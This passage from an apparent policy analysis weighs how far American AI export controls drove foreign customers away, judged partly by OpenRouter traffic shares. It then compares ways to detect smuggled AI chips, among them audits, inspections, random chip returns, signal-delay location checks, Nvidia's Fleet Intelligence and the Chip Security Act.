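Governments could instead offer different versions of a model to different countries, which Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) calls capability tiering. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already two versions for two groups of customers. A foreign user who loses access to only the most dangerous abilities has less reason to look for another supplier, but the developer still has to know which customers belong in which group.

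### Did customers leave?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to depend on American AI. Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a model as free of export-control risk. The order may have helped them find customers, but it can't have caused them to build the models, because that takes much longer than a few days.

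They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Most of that growth must have come before June 2026, because Fortune (2026) found that Chinese models already held the top four places in the week of the order.

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives figures from before and after. They come from OpenRouter, and some of the post's dates are wrong, so the figures are useful mainly as a rough check.

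| Supplier | 2–8 June, before Fable 5 | 9–15 June, release and order | 23–29 June, Fable 5 unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese suppliers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |

The post concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points of share that Anthropic lost after the week of the order. But Fable 5 launched that week, and many people were presumably trying it out. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic's share was down only 1.5 points, and it was handling roughly a fifth more text because OpenRouter's total traffic had grown.

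The Chinese suppliers' combined share fell from 67.6% to 65.8%, so GLM may have gained more of its share from other Chinese models than from Anthropic. The zeros in the GLM row are also doubtful, because the post's daily figures imply that an older GLM model had about 1.3% of traffic in the week of the order.

Those daily figures are the best evidence against a rush to GLM. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, GLM's traffic was 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average of 63 billion. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Customers seem to have responded more to the new model, which cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, than to the loss of Fable 5. Some who might otherwise have waited for Fable 5 probably tried GLM-5.2, but the figures cannot show how many.

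Users also had little time to become dependent on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models. An order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would probably cause more customers to switch, and do more damage to those who could not.

The effect on large buyers may take longer to appear. Fortune (2026) reported in July that potential customers, especially in Europe, now saw a need for alternatives to American models, and that more American companies were discussing open ones. According to DW, President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". These are statements of intent, and a company that adds an open model as a backup may keep buying from Anthropic for as long as it can. Sales figures would then barely change until someone switches off a model again.

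## Measures that detect diversion and what they cost

A company that hosts a model can examine every request it receives, but a chipmaker learns little about a chip after selling it. The chipmaker or BIS could learn more through several checks. Some raise the chance of discovering a diversion. Others make a convincing front company more expensive, or give the seller information that makes it liable if it ships the chips anyway.

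Avellar and Grunewald rated measures they thought could be working within about a year. A "high" rating means even a well-funded buyer with state links would find the measure hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated evader could get past it, and "low" means a moderately well-funded one could do so alone.

| Measure | What it observes | Who carries it out | Rating | What it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
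| Document tracing | Invoices, shipping papers and delivery records | The exporter, an auditor or BIS | Low | The seller's liability |
| Ownership checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | The exporter or an auditor | Medium | The cost of smuggling and the seller's liability |
| On-site inspection | The chips and their serial numbers | BIS or an auditor | High | The chance of detection |
| Video inspection | The chips, through a camera | BIS or an auditor | Medium | The chance of detection |
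| Return requests | Sampled chips that the owner sends in | BIS or an auditor chooses the chips | High | The chance of detection |
| Signal-delay location | How quickly a chip answers a message | The manufacturer, with the owner's cooperation | High | The chance of detection |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. Two of the three measures rated high, return requests and signal delay, are not yet part of export enforcement.

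### Following the paperwork

An auditor traces documents by picking some chips at random and following each one through invoices, shipping records and the receiving site's logs. The main expense is staff time, and Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. They give the method a low rating because people can forge documents. It is also practical only for direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, since following every resale would require records from many small firms abroad.

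Records are more useful after somebody has found a diverted chip. Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with reported links to Alice Huang, the former owner of Megaspeed. The server builder Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Investigators can use this to identify which sale to examine, but not who moved the servers afterwards.

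Tracing also affects liability, because a seller that has reviewed a file with two conflicting destinations can hardly claim that it saw no red flag. Honest buyers already supply most of these documents, so the check gives them little reason to switch to another seller.

### Checking who owns the buyer

Exporters usually collect a customer's name, address and accounts before a sale. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also identify the parent companies, the main shareholders and the site where the chips will run, and check the names against American sanctions and export lists. Automated services can do much of this, but they miss owners who do not appear in their data.

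Even a basic search would probably have stopped Hao Global, the dormant Texas company. It would have helped less in the Super Micro case, where the alleged deception mainly concerned the servers' destination. A smuggler who faces such checks needs a front company with a believable history, which costs more than a registration and a vacant office.

The exporter would also sign a form confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags. An exporter that signed without checking would be making a false statement, which is easier to prove than knowledge of a smuggling plan.

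Ownership checks are the measure most likely to increase leakage. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur with hard-to-trace foreign shareholders may wait months for approval or be refused, and then turn to a reseller who asks fewer questions. The start-up has not smuggled anything, but its money helps keep informal resellers in business, and some of them may also supply smugglers. Limiting stricter checks to high-risk orders reduces this problem, but a seller that fears punishment may treat every unfamiliar customer as high-risk.

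### Inspectors and cameras

On-site inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with a list of the chips that should be there. BIS requires data centres approved under its "validated end user" programme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this requirement to other data centres, which would give inspectors a usable list.

Site visits take a lot of staff time. If two inspectors need a week for each site, including travel and paperwork, they can visit about 45 sites a year. At that rate, BIS's 25 overseas enforcement officials, working in pairs, could make about 540 visits a year if they did nothing else.

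The high rating is also too high if the prosecutors in the Super Micro case are right about the replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, look for tampered labels and compare the staff they meet with names supplied in advance. They add that a powered-on chip can prove its identity cryptographically, which is stronger evidence than a label.

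Video costs less, whether it comes from fixed cameras or from an employee who carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, already uses fixed cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Artificial video is a risk, so the auditor should control the connection and make unexpected requests, such as asking an employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

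Inspections of declared sites can also miss what happens elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected sites in Iraq but failed to detect a secret weapons programme there in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Inspectors who visit a data centre in Malaysia can find that chips are missing, but the visit won't tell them where the chips went.

Inspections could put off honest customers who value confidentiality, especially if cameras run all the time. A bank might move its work to a data centre without cameras, but it would have little reason to buy smuggled chips because it can still get legal ones.

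### How many chips to check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small sample. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being there. For a sample of 60:

Chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The result is nearly the same for a site with 2,000 chips as for one with 36,000. The share of missing chips matters much more. If only 1% are missing, inspectors who check 60 chips find a gap 45% of the time, and they need to check about 300 to reach 95%.

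The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips and choose from it at random. If they choose from the racks the owner shows them, they may never look for the missing ones. The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot fill the gaps before the check and that inspectors recognise every replica. The chance of finding a gap falls to 78% if inspectors mistake half of the replicas for real chips, and to zero if they mistake all of them.

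Checking chips in batches is another mistake. If whole servers are missing, inspectors who check all 64 chips in eight servers have made only eight independent checks, and their chance of detecting missing chips is 34%. They should take each chip from a different server.

A missing chip also does not prove smuggling. At a site with no smuggling where 0.5% of the chips are away for repair, a sample of 60 has a 26% chance of including at least one of those chips. Inspectors therefore need to ask for the repair records before accusing anyone.

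### Asking for chips back

BIS could also require owners to send chips in for inspection. Under a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, it would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A missed deadline would lead to an investigation or a visit. A shorter deadline leaves less time to fetch a chip from another country but is also more inconvenient for honest owners.

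BIS would need a central register showing who owns each chip, and no such register exists. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip. To limit the cost, BIS could start in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and it could lend owners spare chips while theirs were away.

Avellar and Grunewald expect random returns to cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. They say random returns would add only a small fraction to this.

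That is true for a large site but not for a small one, if BIS wants a 95% chance of finding a 5% gap. At a site with 36,000 chips, 60 returns a year would be modest next to about 160 ordinary replacements. At a site with 2,000 chips, 60 returns would be nearly seven times the nine ordinary replacements. If BIS asked for only nine chips there, it would have a 37% chance of finding a 5% gap.

Return requests could therefore deter smaller cloud companies, which have fewer spare chips and less staff. Some might rent capacity from a larger company instead. This would be leakage only if the larger company serves customers the controls are meant to exclude.

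### Private auditors

BIS does not accredit private auditors to check chip exports. IAPS researchers have proposed that it should, because auditors could carry out many more inspections, document reviews and ownership checks than BIS has staff for. Auditors with local knowledge could also read business registers that an American exporter would struggle to use.

An audit could cost a large buyer little per chip. If it cost $50,000, a buyer with 2,000 chips at one site would pay $25 per chip. A buyer of ten chips would pay $5,000 per chip, a fifth of the price of a $25,000 H100, and might look for an unofficial seller. BIS could exempt small orders, but then it would miss purchases like those C4ADS found Chinese institutions with defence ties had made.

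Auditors need supervision too, especially if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Suppose accreditation is worth $5 million to an auditor, and BIS rechecks 5% of its reports and detects any false ones among them. The auditor's expected loss from approving a site with missing chips is then $250,000. A broker with a $53 million margin could easily pay the auditor more than that. Rechecking half the reports would raise the expected loss to $2.5 million, which the broker could still afford to cover.

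The threat of losing accreditation is therefore not enough to keep auditors honest. BIS could assign auditors at random shortly before each visit, so that a smuggler wouldn't know whom to bribe, and prosecutors could charge auditors who lie. Accreditation might also increase exporters' liability, because an exporter that ignored an auditor's warning would have trouble denying that it knew.

### Timing a chip's reply

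A manufacturer can estimate where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the answer. Light covers roughly 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond. Because the message has to travel both ways, the reply time sets a maximum distance:

Maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in southern Malaysia. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that identifies it. If the answer arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, its answer could not arrive after only 3 milliseconds.

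A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because cables follow indirect routes and networks get busy. A chip in Malaysia might take 30 milliseconds to reply when the network is busy. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, and several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and calls this enough to identify the country almost perfectly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres. An error of 60 miles could also matter near the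 Chinese border, and half of the errors are larger than that.

#### Weaknesses and cost

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable adversary could manipulate the delays or compromise a landmark server. The timing also locates only whatever holds the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key, and they propose recognising the chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

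*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that such hardware needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, but not necessarily make it impossible. This standard is more realistic, though someone then has to investigate any chip that shows signs of tampering.

A chip in a box cannot respond, so the method does not detect diversion on the way to a data centre. This is a serious gap, because the alleged Super Micro diversion happened in transit. The method would help only if somebody kept a list of the chips sold and investigated those that had not responded by a certain date. A missing response would then be a warning sign, though some legitimate data centres keep their chips off outside networks.

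Location verification is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware (the software built into the chip) at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Spread over 100,000 chips, $12.5 million a year is $125 per chip. Smugglers' markups are far higher, so this cost would not drive an honest buyer to them.

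Location checks can also make inspection visits more efficient. BIS could continuously check chips' locations by timing their responses, ask for a video inspection when something looked wrong, and send inspectors only if doubts remained.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia launched its own location software in December 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

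On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. It also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Cryptographic identification works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so a report from an H100 or H200 is weaker proof that the chip is where its owner claims.

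The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed but not to a front company that poses as another kind of business. It could still increase Nvidia's liability. If location data on Nvidia's own service showed that chips had moved to China, Nvidia would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to ask questions. That risk gives Nvidia a reason to investigate, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to collect no more data than they have to.

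### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026.

By early December it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put it in the annual defence bill. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

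The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The reporting duty could matter as much as the tracking, because a company that kept quiet about a suspicious customer would break the law even if it had not arranged the smuggling.

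Descriptions of the bill differ on whether it makes tracking compulsory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says that the committee's version does not force companies to install tracking technology and accepts some of their existing security practices. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it requires companies to verify where their chips are and would allow periodic site audits for data centres without outside connections. Both descriptions can be right if companies must verify the location but may choose the method.

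That flexibility protects honest buyers with unusual needs, but a manufacturer could pick the weakest method the rules allow. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that the Commerce Department could require additional methods. The commerce secretary could also waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea. The secretary would have a year to write the rules, so if the bill becomes law in December 2026, companies may not know exactly what they have to do until late 2027.

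### Objections from industry and China

Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible. "Untested" is still partly fair, since there seem to be no published results from a large trial against people trying to cheat.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that location data cannot show whether a chip in Singapore is serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. The data can still show that the chip has not gone to Shenzhen, but customer checks at cloud companies are a better way to find out who uses it.

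Nvidia has also said it wants its chips to have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. It does not ban a manufacturer from adding one.

The location records are also sensitive because they could show an attacker where a company or ministry keeps its computers. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by storing only the country and deleting the exact measurements. New firmware may have flaws, although customers already rely on Nvidia's firmware to run their chips.

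China has made a similar objection. Beijing warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities and, after security reviews, stopped Chinese technology companies from buying its hardware, according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA Stock*. Nvidia says its software has no kill switch, but a foreign government can't easily verify that. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its stated security concerns may not be its only reason for objecting.

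Few buyers outside China could easily switch to another supplier to avoid tracking. AMD would face the same American law, and Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export. If Huawei had plenty to sell, a government that distrusted the United States might well choose Huawei's chips over ones that report their location to an American company.

Tracking could increase smuggling most directly inside China. If Beijing banned legal H200s because they reported their location, companies that still wanted Nvidia chips would have to smuggle them in. For now the effect would be small, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China. If sales resume, BIS could rely on inspections instead of tracking. Licensed buyers in China have already had to accept inspections, but Beijing would need to let the inspectors in.
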